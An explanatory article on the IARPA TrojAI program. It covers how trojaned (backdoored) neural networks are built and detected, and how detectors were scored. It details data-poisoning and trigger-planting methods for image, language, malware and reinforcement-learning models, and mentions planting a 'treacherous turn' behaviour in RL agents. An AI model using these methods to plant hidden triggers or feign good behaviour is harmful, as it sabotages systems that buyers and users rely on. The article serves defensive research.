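# The IARPA TrojAI program and classifiers that detect trojaned neural networks

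## What is a trojaned model, and what did the TrojAI program set out to do?

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a research program on detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in neural networks. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US government agency that funds research for the intelligence community, ran it from 2019 to the mid-2020s. Research teams under contract, called performers, wrote detectors, which are programs that estimate the probability that a trained neural network contains a trojan. Separate test teams built 19,264 networks and scored the detectors on networks that the performers could not see.

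A trojan is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Many papers call this a "backdoor". A clean model has no trojan. Trojans are possible because a neural network learns its rules from examples rather than having them written by hand. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the network's outputs match the labels on the examples. Any pattern in the examples can end up in the weights, including one that an attacker added.

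### The stop sign and the sticky note

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example, a classifier of US traffic signs trained to read a stop sign correctly unless the sign has a yellow Post-it note on it, in which case it reports a speed limit sign. The sabotaged network lost less than 1% in accuracy on ordinary images.

An attacker who controls the training takes some photographs of stop signs, adds a yellow square to each, changes their label from "stop" to "speed limit" and mixes them back into the training set. Training then pushes the network to read ordinary signs correctly but answer "speed limit" when a stop sign and a yellow square occur together. Gu and colleagues illustrate why this should be feasible with a second small network that looks only for the yellow square and overrules the main one when it finds it. The attacker usually cannot add such a network,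 because the customer specifies the architecture, but training on the altered images can find weights that make the customer's architecture do both jobs.

A trojan's effectiveness is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 1,000 photographs of stop signs with yellow squares produce 950 answers of "speed limit", the ASR is 95%. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, put the ASR of some of the program's models at 90–95% in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*. He also pointed out that the trigger in this example is the combination of the stop sign and the yellow square, so the square would probably have no effect on a yield sign.

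Besides a patch, a trigger can be a phrase in a text model's input or a colour filter over a whole photograph. The program's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, gives an example in which the attacker adds nothing artificial to the scene. A system that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues is trojaned to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A trojan can send every input with the trigger to one wrong class, or it can shift every class at once, as in an attack on handwritten digits that makes the model read each digit $i$ as $i+1$ (and 9 as 0).

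### Why an accuracy test does not find it

A customer's natural check is to run the model on held-out examples, a validation set, and count the correct answers. Gu and colleagues write this as a rule: accept the delivered weights $\Theta'$ only if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*,$$

where $F_{\Theta'}$ is the network with those weights, $\mathcal{A}$ its accuracy on the validation set $D_{valid}$, and $a^*$ the accuracy the customer demands. The attacker never sees $D_{valid}$ and does not need to. Doing well on ordinary inputs is what training aims at anyway.

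Validation accuracy is a weak check for trojans. If a fraction $p$ of the validation images carries the trigger, the trojan can lower the measured accuracy by at most $p$ times its ASR. With no yellow squares in the set, $p$ is zero, and even a trojan that works every time does not lower the measured accuracy. With one yellow square in 10,000 images, the loss is at most 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The attack also needs a rare trigger for another reason. IARPA notes that a trigger common in normal operation would spoil the system's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious. Enlarging the test set does not help much unless the tester knows what to put in it, because there are far too many possible combinations of patch, colour, position and class pair to try one by one.

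A detector can also mistake a clean model for a trojaned one, because some patches make clean models fail too. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a trained network, exist for models that nobody has tampered with. Clean models can also pick up trigger-like weaknesses, called natural trojans, from ordinary data. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes false positives as a major problem throughout, and many of them were ordinary misclassification errors that a detector took for a trojan. TrojAI counted a model as trojaned only if the test team had planted something in it, so a clean model with an exploitable weakness still counted as clean. A detector that checks only whether some patch can change a model's output will wrongly flag such models as trojaned.

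### What the buyer can and cannot see

A threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and what the defender has access to. In TrojAI, the defender is a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot inspect the training data or the training process. Reese and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that organisations get their models from vendors, from open repositories, or by adapting a model that somebody else trained. Even a buyer with access to the data would struggle to inspect it, because modern training sets draw on public sources too large to check example by example.

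Adapting a trojaned model to a new task does not reliably remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues retrained their trojaned US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, and the new classifier still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. Someone who downloads a trojaned model and fine-tunes it for another purpose may therefore inherit the trojan, with effects the attacker did not plan in detail.

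*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes dataset-level detection, which searches the training data for doctored examples; input-level detection, which judges whether a given input will set off a trojan; and model-level detection, which judges whether the model as a whole is trojaned. The buyer in TrojAI has no training data, so dataset-level detection is not possible. Input-level detection has to run alongside the model while it is in use. The program concentrated on model-level detection because it can be done before anyone deploys the model.

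The buyer does have one substantial advantage, which is having the model itself, including its weights. Researchers call this white-box access. A defender who rents a model through an online service has black-box access, and can only send inputs and read the outputs.

TrojAI is best understood as preparation for an attack that is known to work in the laboratory but that nobody has yet caught being used at scale. Reese and colleagues concede that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and say that running TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This result is only mildly reassuring, because a detector that misses some trojans cannot rule out their presence in a repository.

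### From solicitation to final report

IARPA presented the program to potential contractors at a proposers' day on 26 February 2019, published the solicitation on 2 May, and accepted proposals until 25 July. Work began in 2020. The stated goal was software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans in AIs before they are deployed".

The program ran in rounds, each a challenge with its own task, models and public leaderboard, and outside teams could also enter. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text followed in 2021. An extension in 2022 added a second phase with more domains, and over the next two years the rounds expanded to include malware detection and game-playing agents. Large language models came late because the test teams needed models whose weights were open to researchers, and Meta's LLaMA, released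 in February 2023, was among the first. The last rounds are dated October and December 2024, and the final report is dated 23 January 2026. The program's manager, the test teams and the competing performers helped write it, so it is a first-hand account but not an independent one.

The 2022 extension also added mitigation, which means removing or neutralising a trojan while keeping the model useful, because discarding an expensive model whenever a detector flags it is often impractical. In 2024 the program held dedicated mitigation rounds for image classifiers and language models. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that mitigation reduces some of a model's ordinary accuracy, with no benefit if the model was clean, and cannot guarantee that the trojan is gone.

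Four organisations held the main contracts for building detectors:

- ARM, the chip designer
- the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI)
- SRI International
- Peraton, formerly Perspecta, a name that survives in some leaderboard entries

These teams included university groups, and some results appear under the name of a university, such as Purdue or Indiana University Bloomington (IUB), rather than that of the contractor.

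Four other organisations did the testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluation machines and the leaderboards. The other three partners were the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL), the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU SEI) and Sandia National Laboratories.

### A table in which each row is a model

Many of the detectors are meta-classifiers, which learn to classify other neural networks. Each row of a meta-classifier's training table represents an entire network, rather than one photograph as it might for an ordinary classifier, and is labeled clean or trojaned.

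Here is a toy version for traffic-sign classifiers, with invented numbers. A "query" is an image the defender feeds to every model, and the score is the model's confidence that the image shows a speed limit sign.

| Model | Largest last-layer weight | Spread of last-layer weights | Score on query 1 | Score on query 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model 1 | 0.31 | 0.052 | 0.04 | 0.11 | clean |
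| Shadow model 2 | 0.47 | 0.058 | 0.22 | 0.35 | trojaned |
| Shadow model 3 | 0.29 | 0.055 | 0.07 | 0.09 | clean |
| Shadow model 4 | 0.44 | 0.061 | 0.19 | 0.41 | trojaned |
| Model under test | 0.45 | 0.056 | 0.20 | 0.33 | ? |

Shadow models are networks that the defender trains, some clean and some trojaned, only to provide labelled rows. A classifier fitted to the four labelled rows would probably classify the last model as trojaned. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, the defender starts with shadow models and their labels, $\{(f_1, b_1), \dots, (f_m, b_m)\}$, picks a function $\mathcal{F}$ that turns a model into a list of numbers, and trains the meta-classifier on the pairs $(\mathcal{F}(f_i), b_i)$. To judge a new model $f_{target}$, the defender applies the meta-classifier to $\mathcal{F}(f_{target})$.

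Real tables are much harder to learn from than this one. A network can have millions of weights, so there may be millions of candidate columns, while each row requires a full training run. With many columns and few rows, a classifier easily finds patterns that hold only by chance. The rows also have to resemble the models the defender will examine later, and the defender does not know what the attacker did. TrojAI eased the shortage of rows by publishing labelled models for each round, so performers did not have to train every model themselves.

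Detectors differ mainly in what they extract from a model. Weight analysis, which corresponds to the second and third columns of the table, uses only the parameters and never runs the model, so it needs no sample images or texts. Typical features are the minimum, maximum and mean of each layer's weights, or the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A standard classifier then uses these features to estimate the probability that the model is trojaned. Once the classifier is trained, checking another model takes little compute, but the result doesn't indicate what the trigger might be.

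Query-based meta-classifiers use the fourth and fifth columns, the model's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, so they require only black-box access. The queries don't have to contain the attacker's trigger. The assumption is that planting a trojan also slightly changes the model's outputs on other inputs, in a way that a classifier can learn. Xu and colleagues start with random queries and adjust them together with the meta-classifier to find those on which clean and trojaned models differ most. Their work predates the first TrojAI round. Reese and colleagues name weight analysis and trigger inversion as the program's two main strategies and don't treat query-based meta-classifiers as a separate family, but some performers did train classifiers on models' outputs.

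Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. For an image classifier, the detector takes clean pictures of one class, such as stop signs, and picks a wrong answer, such as "speed limit". It then computes which small changes to the pixels would raise the score of that wrong answer, makes them, and repeats. If the search ends with a small patch that flips nearly every stop sign, the model is suspect, and the defender has a candidate trigger to examine. The search takes a lot of computation, because the detector usually does not know which classes the attacker chose and may have to try many of them. Natural trojans can also mislead the detector, because they yield the same kind of patch. Reese and colleagues nonetheless judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds.

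Trigger inversion and meta-classifiers overlap. SRI's TopoTrigger, for instance, searches for several candidate triggers in each model and measures their shape, their colour and how reliably they change the model's answer. It then uses those measurements as features for a classifier trained on labelled models.

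## How were the clean and trojaned models made?

Roughly half of TrojAI's 19,264 models contain a trojan. The models' weights take up 3,258.6 GB. The models belong to 27 datasets, one for each round. Every dataset has a public training set and a withheld test set, and most also have a second withheld set, the holdout set.

| Domain | Dates in round names | Rounds | Models | Training models per round | Weights (GB) |
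|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Jun 2020 – Jun 2024 | 6 | 6,790 | 287–1,104 | 1,042.3 |
| Text tasks (sentiment, question answering and others) | Mar 2021 – Aug 2023 | 6 | 6,882 | 48–1,656 | 1,087.5 |
| Object detection | Aug 2022 – Feb 2023 | 2 | 918 | 121–144 | 207.6 |
| Cybersecurity | Dec 2022 – Dec 2024 | 6 | 2,568 | 48–384 | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Jul 2023 – Oct 2024 | 4 | 1,912 | 48–238 | 61.2 |
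| Large language models | Apr 2024 – Oct 2024 | 3 | 194 | 2–12 | 815.4 |

Large language models make up about 1% of the collection but a quarter of its storage. The largest has 9 billion parameters, while some cybersecurity and reinforcement learning models have only a few small layers. Performers had at least 1,000 training models in each image round of 2020, but at most 12 in any language-model round. The later sets were smaller partly because of cost, but the test teams also shrank them on purpose to encourage more general detectors. *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is Now Live on the Leaderboard* (Majurski, 2023) announced a reinforcement learning round that opened with a single example model and a plan to release the training data in stages.

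The dates and counts are slightly inconsistent. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020) gives 29 October as the opening date of the round named "dec2020". For the second object detection round, NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* lists 128 training models and 192 models in each withheld set. The program's final tally, which the table follows, lists 121 training models and 185 and 180 models in the withheld sets.

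The teams also kept 28,235 models that they did not use, more than they released. Some had missed the accuracy requirement, and others were surplus from planting trojans in bulk. More than half (15,464) come from the March 2021 sentiment round, which released 2,664. We can't use the total of 28,235 to calculate how often an attempt to build a model failed, because it includes the surplus models.

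### From a road scene to a trojaned classifier

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes the open-source tools that researchers at JHU/APL wrote to produce trojaned models in large numbers. The datagen module makes the training examples, and the modelgen module trains networks on them. Datagen can rotate, resize or recolour the sign, the background and the trigger separately before merging them into one picture.

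Next, modelgen reads a table that lists, for each picture, the file, the true label, the label to use in training, and whether the picture contains the trigger. An ordinary picture of class 1 has a 1 in both label columns, while a triggered picture might have a true label of 1 and a training label of 2. Researchers call such a picture "poisoned". Because the table keeps both labels, the builders can later check the model's ordinary accuracy and whether the trojan works.

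The first round, which NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents, shows the whole process:

1. Pick five signs from a collection of 600 invented traffic signs. These are the classes that the model has to tell apart.
2. Distort a sign to imitate a viewing angle and paste it somewhere in an urban or rural road scene. Vary the weather, add noise, and rotate, mirror, shift or zoom the picture, so that the model can't rely on one fixed view.
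3. For a trojaned model, place a polygon with 3 to 12 sides on some of the signs. It has one random colour and covers around 6% or around 20% of the sign.
4. Change the labels of those pictures to the attacker's target class. Poisoned pictures make up around 10% or around 50% of the target class.
5. Train a network on the result. Round 1 used three standard image architectures: ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.
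6. Keep the network only if it classifies more than 99% of pictures correctly.

For a clean model, the builders leave out steps 3 and 4.

The JHU/APL software tests each model on clean pictures, on triggered pictures, and on clean pictures from only the attacked class, because ordinary accuracy cannot confirm that the model has learned the trojan. The third test catches errors on the attacked class that overall accuracy can hide. If a model has 25 equally common classes and the attack makes it misclassify every clean picture in one of them, its overall accuracy can still be 96%.

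Planting a trojan does not always work. Karra and colleagues trained 2,160 small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to classify a 4 with a trigger as a 5. There were 15 networks for each of 144 combinations of trigger pattern, placement, rotation, batch size and poisoning rate. A network counted as a success if it reached 95% accuracy on both clean and triggered data. Nearly every network succeeded when the trigger was always in the same place.

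When the trigger moved around the picture, networks were less likely to pass with more poisoning. For one unrotated pattern, 41 of 45 networks passed at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 6 of 45 at 50%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. A plausible reason is that a network that can't yet recognise the trigger in every position is trained on many fours that look alike to it but have contradictory labels, which makes it worse at classifying ordinary fours.

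Mistakes in the construction software can also make the labels wrong. In Round 1, a bug left some models labeled "poisoned" although they had no trigger. NIST's documentation lists four such models in the training set and two in the test set, while a NIST notice to participants lists two in each. Both sources agree that two of the 100 test models had the wrong label, so a detector that judged every model correctly would have scored 98%.

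NIST designed Round 1 as an experiment on what makes a trojan hard to detect. It varied the architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned pictures, then plotted detectors' errors against each. None of the three correlated strongly with the errors. NIST therefore varied other factors in Round 2, which its *image-classification-aug2020* lists as the number of classes (5 to 25), the type of trigger, and whether the trojan attacks one class, two classes or all of them. The round also used more than 20 architectures, and the share of poisoned pictures could be as low as 1%.

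### Where and when a trigger works

The simplest trojan in the image rounds, which the test teams call a one-to-one mapping, makes the model misclassify one source class as one target class. A red triangle might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

One model can contain several of these mappings, and TrojAI used up to four. For example, one polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 while another turns class 5 into class 1. The teams could have added more, but they worried this would cause extra misclassifications that a detector might wrongly flag as further trojans. They also built models in which one source class has two possible targets, so that a red polygon turns class 2 into class 3 and a blue one turns it into class 4. This only works if the two triggers look different enough for the model to distinguish them.

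TrojAI's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) introduced the first models with several triggers at once, and also the first triggers with conditions attached. The main conditions in the image rounds were these:

- **Class.** The trigger works only on the source class. A global trigger, by contrast, sends a picture of any class to the target.
- **Position.** The polygon has to be in a certain part of the picture, such as the bottom left of the sign. The teams call this a spatial condition.
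- **Colour.** A red polygon works and a blue one of the same shape does nothing. This is a spectral condition.

The second object detection round added conditions on texture and shape. With a spatial condition, identical polygons can have different effects depending on their position. For example, a red triangle placed at the top might turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign, while the same triangle at the bottom might turn it into a yield sign.

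The builders have to train the model on these conditions. Suppose every training picture with a red triangle shows a stop sign relabelled "speed limit". The network could learn to answer "speed limit" whenever a red triangle appears, and it would then misread yield signs with triangles too. To prevent this, the test teams also put the triangle on yield signs and left their labels as "yield". The network then has to learn the combination of stop sign and triangle, because the triangle alone no longer predicts the label. The teams taught the other conditions in the same way, using decoys in the wrong place or colour.

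In the second object detection round, NIST put decoys into the training data of some clean models as well. Otherwise, only trojaned models would have had triggers in their training data, and a meta-classifier might learn to recognise traces of training on odd polygons. It could then score well on the benchmark without detecting the hidden behaviour.

Conditions also make trigger inversion harder, because the right polygon has no effect if a detector tries it on an image of the wrong class or in the wrong corner of an image of the right class.

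Round 2 introduced another kind of trigger, Instagram-style filters that recolour the whole photograph, for example by giving it a sepia tone. Many trigger inversion methods search for a small patch that changes the model's answer, but a filter has no such patch.

All of these trojans are in the weights. An attacker can also hide one in the architecture, for instance by adding a component that does nothing until the trigger appears. TrojAI left out architectural trojans because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published architecture and ask about any difference.

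### Zebras, lava and PDF files

An object detection model draws a box around each object in a picture and labels each box, so an attacker can interfere with the boxes as well as the labels. In one example from the program, a small patch on one zebra makes the model draw no box around that zebra, while it still finds the rest of the herd. NIST calls this an evasion trigger. Other triggers change a box's label, move the box by its own length or add a box where there should be none. A trigger can also be global, which in object detection means that one patch affects every object of the attacked class in the picture.

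Reinforcement learning requires a different method because it has no fixed set of labelled pictures to alter. An agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts its weights to increase those rewards. The test teams planted trojans by changing the reward.

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, explain how this worked in LavaWorld, a small grid game. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a green square in the bottom-right corner. A line of lava with a single gap lies in between, and stepping into lava ends the game. At time step $t$, out of a maximum of $T$, the ordinary reward is

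$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.9\,\dfrac{t}{T} & \text{if the agent is at the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it as an array of small numbers. The trigger either adds a constant between 20 and 200 to all of these numbers or multiplies them all by a factor between 10 and 24, with results wrapping around at 256. While the trigger is present, the agent gets a positive reward for stepping into lava and nothing for reaching the goal.

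To train a trojaned agent, Ashcraft and colleagues ran ten copies of the game in parallel, eight clean and two with the trigger and the altered reward. They paused every 100,000 observations to test the agent over 100 games. Training stopped once the agent reached the goal in more than 98% of clean games and walked into lava in more than 95% of triggered ones. The 60 trojaned agents with a small convolutional network averaged 99% and 98% on these two measures.

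This trigger is not very realistic. Ordinary play never produces the altered numbers, so an attacker would have to tamper with the signal somewhere between the agent's sensors and its network. Ashcraft and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution trigger. An in-distribution trigger can occur in the environment itself, so an attacker could arrange it without tampering with the agent.

Randomized LavaWorld has an in-distribution trigger. Lava squares appear at random, and the trigger is a cross of five of them, which rarely forms by chance. Once the agent has seen the cross, the reward changes for the rest of the game, and only the lava squares in the cross earn anything. The builders could force the cross to appear during training, since waiting for it to appear by chance would have taken too long. Ashcraft and colleagues found that in-distribution triggers can take more effort to implement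 and be harder for models to learn, but that ordinary data poisoning can still plant them.

Two later rounds also used in-distribution triggers. In Colorful Memory, the agent has to remember an object from the first room to choose the correct turn at the end of a corridor. A pattern of wall colours makes a trojaned agent choose the wrong turn. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent reaches either object, so it has to remember the trigger too. In a simulated driving task, the trigger is the movement of other objects in the scene, for example when they flank or tail the agent's vehicle. The trojaned vehicle then heads for the obstacle it should avoid.

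The test team also tried to produce a trojan-like change of behaviour without planting a trojan. They built simple environments that rewarded a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI system behaves well until its human observers can no longer stop it. No agent developed this behaviour through ordinary training, but the team could easily plant it with poisoned data.

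In the malware rounds, unlike the image rounds, the attacker doesn't change any labels. In the first malware round, from December 2022, small networks classified PDF files as benign or malicious using 135 measurements per file, such as the number of pages and the number of embedded scripts. The builders took a clean model and worked out which measurements influenced its answers most. To make the trigger, they chose between 3 and 30 of these and set them to either the most common or the least common values in the data.

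The builders added the trigger to some of the benign files and kept the label "benign". A model trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless document, so an attacker can later add it to a malicious file to get that file past the model. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the labels are all correct. The builders also discarded any altered set of measurements that could not belong to a valid PDF. Otherwise, the trojan might respond only to files that nobody could create.

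### Clean models that look trojaned

The test teams tried to build clean models that detectors would not mistake for trojaned ones. This was part of the reason for the 99% accuracy requirement, since the fewer ordinary mistakes a model makes, the fewer a detector can confuse with a trojan.

High accuracy does not protect a model against adversarial examples. This problem had affected the schedule by October 2020, when Kulp-McDowall told participants that the program was moving directly from Round 2 to Round 3, partly because of concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data.

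Round 3 kept the design of Round 2 and added adversarial training. While the network trains, the builders search for small changes to its pictures that make it fail, and then train it on the changed pictures with their correct labels. In symbols, they replace a picture $x$ with $x + \delta$, where no pixel value may change by more than a limit $\epsilon$:

$$|\delta_j| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } j.$$

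NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* lists limits ($\epsilon$) of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The builders attacked either 10% or 30% of the training batches. They used two methods, projected gradient descent and "Fast is Better than Free". Projected gradient descent alters the picture in 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, each of size $2\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and eight steps, each step moves a pixel value by 2/255, so four steps in one direction reach the limit. "Fast is Better than Free" takes a single larger step and needs less computing time. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the Round 4 training models as adversarially trained too.

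This training can widen the gap between clean and trojaned models, because a robust clean model should be harder to fool with a change that nobody planted. But it protects against faint changes spread over the whole picture, whereas a polygon trigger is a large change to a small area. A bright red triangle on a blue sign, for example, changes some pixel values by far more than 16/255, so a patch like this could still fool a clean model from Round 3.

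Performers still had to write their own filters to remove false positives. Some of the ambiguity is probably unavoidable, because attackers can use an adversarial pattern as their trigger.

### Random weights or a downloaded model

An attacker can train a model from scratch on poisoned data, or plant a trojan in a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. The two methods correspond to different threats. A dishonest vendor might build the entire model, while someone else could download a popular model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, fine-tune a trojan into it and upload the result under a similar name.

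TrojAI trained its models from scratch whenever it could. Models trained this way each start from their own random weights, so even two that do the same job end up with very different weights. Fine-tuned copies of one public model all stay close to the original. A defender who has the original can subtract its weights from a copy's to see what changed, which makes weight analysis much easier.

The models in the early image classification rounds were trained from scratch. LavaWorld's agents also learned the game and the trojan together, in the parallel copies described above. The object detection rounds were among the first to start from public pre-trained models. Every round with large language models used fine-tuning, because training even a small language model from scratch would have cost too much.

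The move to pre-trained models makes the rounds harder to compare. The task, the architectures and the source of the weights all changed between the early image classification rounds and the object detection rounds, so a difference in trojan detection accuracy can't be attributed to the task alone.

The second object detection round also changed the models' spare capacity, meaning how much larger a network is than its ordinary task requires. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, describes the round's models as having more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs used in the first object detection round. NIST wanted to know whether spare capacity makes a trojan easier to plant and how it affects detection. The round used artificial traffic scenes and aerial photographs, with three object detection architectures.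 One of them, DETR, trained so unstably that NIST built no DETR models on the aerial photographs, so DETR can't be compared across the two image types.

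## How were detectors tested and scored?

TrojAI ran detectors on withheld models, a practice it called sequestered evaluation. Reese and colleagues explain that if NIST had sent out the test models and asked for answers, there would have been room for manual work. A researcher could have studied a suspicious model's inputs and outputs, found the trojan by eye, and corrected the detector's answer. The program's goal was software that could assess a model without human help. This required extra engineering, because research code usually runs under its author's supervision and the detectors had to run without any.

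### One submission, from upload to score

A performer first packs the detector and its libraries into a container, a single file that should run the same way on any compatible machine. The performer can then try it on NIST's "smoke test" server, which runs it on a few public training models only to check for crashes. In the last cybersecurity round, NIST used one clean model and one trojaned model for the smoke test.

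According to NIST's *Submission*, a team entered the official test by uploading its container to Google Drive and sharing it with a NIST account. Security policy blocked incoming connections to the test system, so NIST's server checked the drive about every ten minutes and fetched any new containers, which then joined a queue. Each team could submit about every 12 hours.

When the container's turn comes, the server copies it into a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the system) that has no network connection. The server runs the container once for each withheld model, giving the detector the model file and a few example inputs. The detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the model contains a trojan. In the first object detection round, the detector also received the clean dataset into which the builders had put the triggers. The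 buyer in the program's threat model does not have this dataset, although it was public.

Detectors had limited computing time. Kulp-McDowall announced an increase in the limit from 24 to 36 hours for Round 3, whose test set had 288 models. That allowed 7.5 minutes per model, down from 10 minutes for each of the 144 models in Round 2. A model with 25 classes has 600 possible pairs of source and target class, so a trigger inversion detector that tried every pair in Round 3 would have had 0.75 seconds for each.

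If the detector runs out of time or writes something unreadable, NIST fills in 0.5 for the missing answer. The server then compares the answers with the true labels and posts the score on the public leaderboard. The team also gets a log. NIST removes anything the detector printed during the official test, because it could otherwise print details of the hidden models.

From Round 9, NIST also required a "configure" mode, in which the container relearns its settings from a new set of labelled models. This lets other people adapt a detector to similar models without its developers' help.

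### What a confident mistake costs

The main score was initially cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to how much probability it gave to the wrong answer. Let $y$ be 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and let $p$ be the detector's trojan probability. The penalty for one model is

$$\ell(y,p) = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

and the score is the average penalty over all the models, so lower is better. For a clean model, only the second term counts:

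| Trojan probability given to a clean model | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |

A buyer who rejects every model scored above 0.5 would wrongly reject a clean model scored at either 0.9 or 0.999, but the cross-entropy loss is three times as large at 0.999. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 whatever the labels are. The pass mark in Round 1 was half of that, 0.3465.

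Suppose a detector classifies 90 of 100 models correctly and always outputs either 0.001 or 0.999. The loss is almost zero for each correct output and 6.9 for each of the ten mistakes, so the average is 0.69, about the same as if it had output 0.5 for every model. Now suppose the team clips the outputs to between 0.1 and 0.9. The loss becomes 0.11 for each correct output and 2.3 for each mistake. The average drops to 0.33, which would have passed Round 1, although the detector still makes the same ten mistakes.

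With these numbers, clipping improves the score when more than about 2% of the answers are wrong. Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned to clip and spent significant time adjusting their probabilities.

A detector that is right nine times out of ten should report 90% confidence rather than 99.9%. Probabilities that match the actual frequencies in this way are called calibrated, and a buyer has good reason to want them. But this work on calibration distracted from the program's main problem, which was telling trojaned models from clean ones.

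### Why the program moved to AUC

The program eventually made ROC-AUC (AUC) its main score. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance, and 1.0 is perfect.

For example, suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean models score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model (the exception is 0.4 against 0.45), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the detector rescaled all six scores to between 0.50 and 0.51 without changing their order, the AUC would stay the same.

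AUC stands for "area under the curve", which describes another way to calculate it. If a detector flags every model scoring above some threshold as trojaned, it catches some share of the trojaned models and wrongly flags some share of the clean ones. Plotting the first share against the second for every threshold traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUC is the area under it.

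A detector can do well on one score and poorly on the other. Reese and colleagues report that a weight analysis detector by ICSI had an AUC of 0.72 in its third malware round, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than always answering 0.5. They attribute high cross-entropy in these results to occasional, very confident mistakes.

AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but a buyer deciding whether to accept a single model also needs a threshold. A detector whose scores all lie between 0.50 and 0.51 can have an AUC of 1.0 and still flag every clean model at the obvious threshold of 0.5. AUC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms to be useful.

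The leaderboard also displayed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label, but it never became the main score. It also rewards calibration, but the penalty for any single mistake is at most 1. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of being trojaned, the penalty is 0.998, compared with 0.81 for a probability of 0.9.

### Training, test and holdout models

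Performers built their detectors on the training set, and NIST scored them on the test set for the leaderboard. The holdout set was for checking whether a detector with a good leaderboard score also did well on models that had not been used to choose it.

This check is necessary because scores can leak information about a test set even if nobody outside NIST sees it. Each submission receives a score, and a team that keeps the changes that raise its score will gradually fit its detector to those particular models. Reese and colleagues compare this to doing gradient ascent by hand, the step-by-step improvement that training algorithms carry out automatically.

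Luck alone can produce the same effect. A team that submits every 12 hours for ten days makes 20 submissions. If each one labels 12 test models at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one labels nine or more correctly. With 100 test models, the chance that any of the 20 labels 75 or more correctly is negligible.

A determined team could work out models' labels from the score. For example, a container could output 0.5 for 99 of 100 models and 0.9 for the other, which it identifies by some quirk of its weights. Compared with outputting 0.5 for every model, this lowers the average cross-entropy by 0.006 if that model is trojaned and raises it by 0.016 if it is clean. Ordinary tuning leaks the same kind of information more slowly.

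After Round 1, NIST ran the five containers that had passed on the test set against the 100 holdout models. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives their cross-entropies as 0.22, 0.23, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.41. The last two missed the pass mark of 0.3465. Because the other three still passed, NIST concluded that the participants had not collectively overfitted the test set.

That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The 95% confidence margins were between 0.08 and 0.13. If these apply in each direction, the last three scores are too close to the pass mark to be clear passes or failures. Scores would also probably have fallen somewhat without any tuning, because NIST had picked these containers for doing well on the test set, and some had probably been lucky. In Round 4, Reese and colleagues found signs of overfitting to the training models but not to the test set.

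NIST later kept old rounds open to new submissions and ran the holdout models only when it wanted to check for overfitting. The three language-model rounds had no holdout sets, so NIST could not run this check for them.

The deliberate cuts to the training sets were sometimes abrupt. The sentiment round in March 2021 had 1,656 training models and the one in April had 48, while the test set shrank only from 504 models to 480. Some later rounds provided only one clean and one trojaned model. Reese and colleagues wanted detectors that could adjust to a new kind of model from a single example, because a real buyer may have little other information. The decline wasn't steady, and a network-traffic round in March 2024 had 384 training models, eight times as many as the similar round a month earlier.

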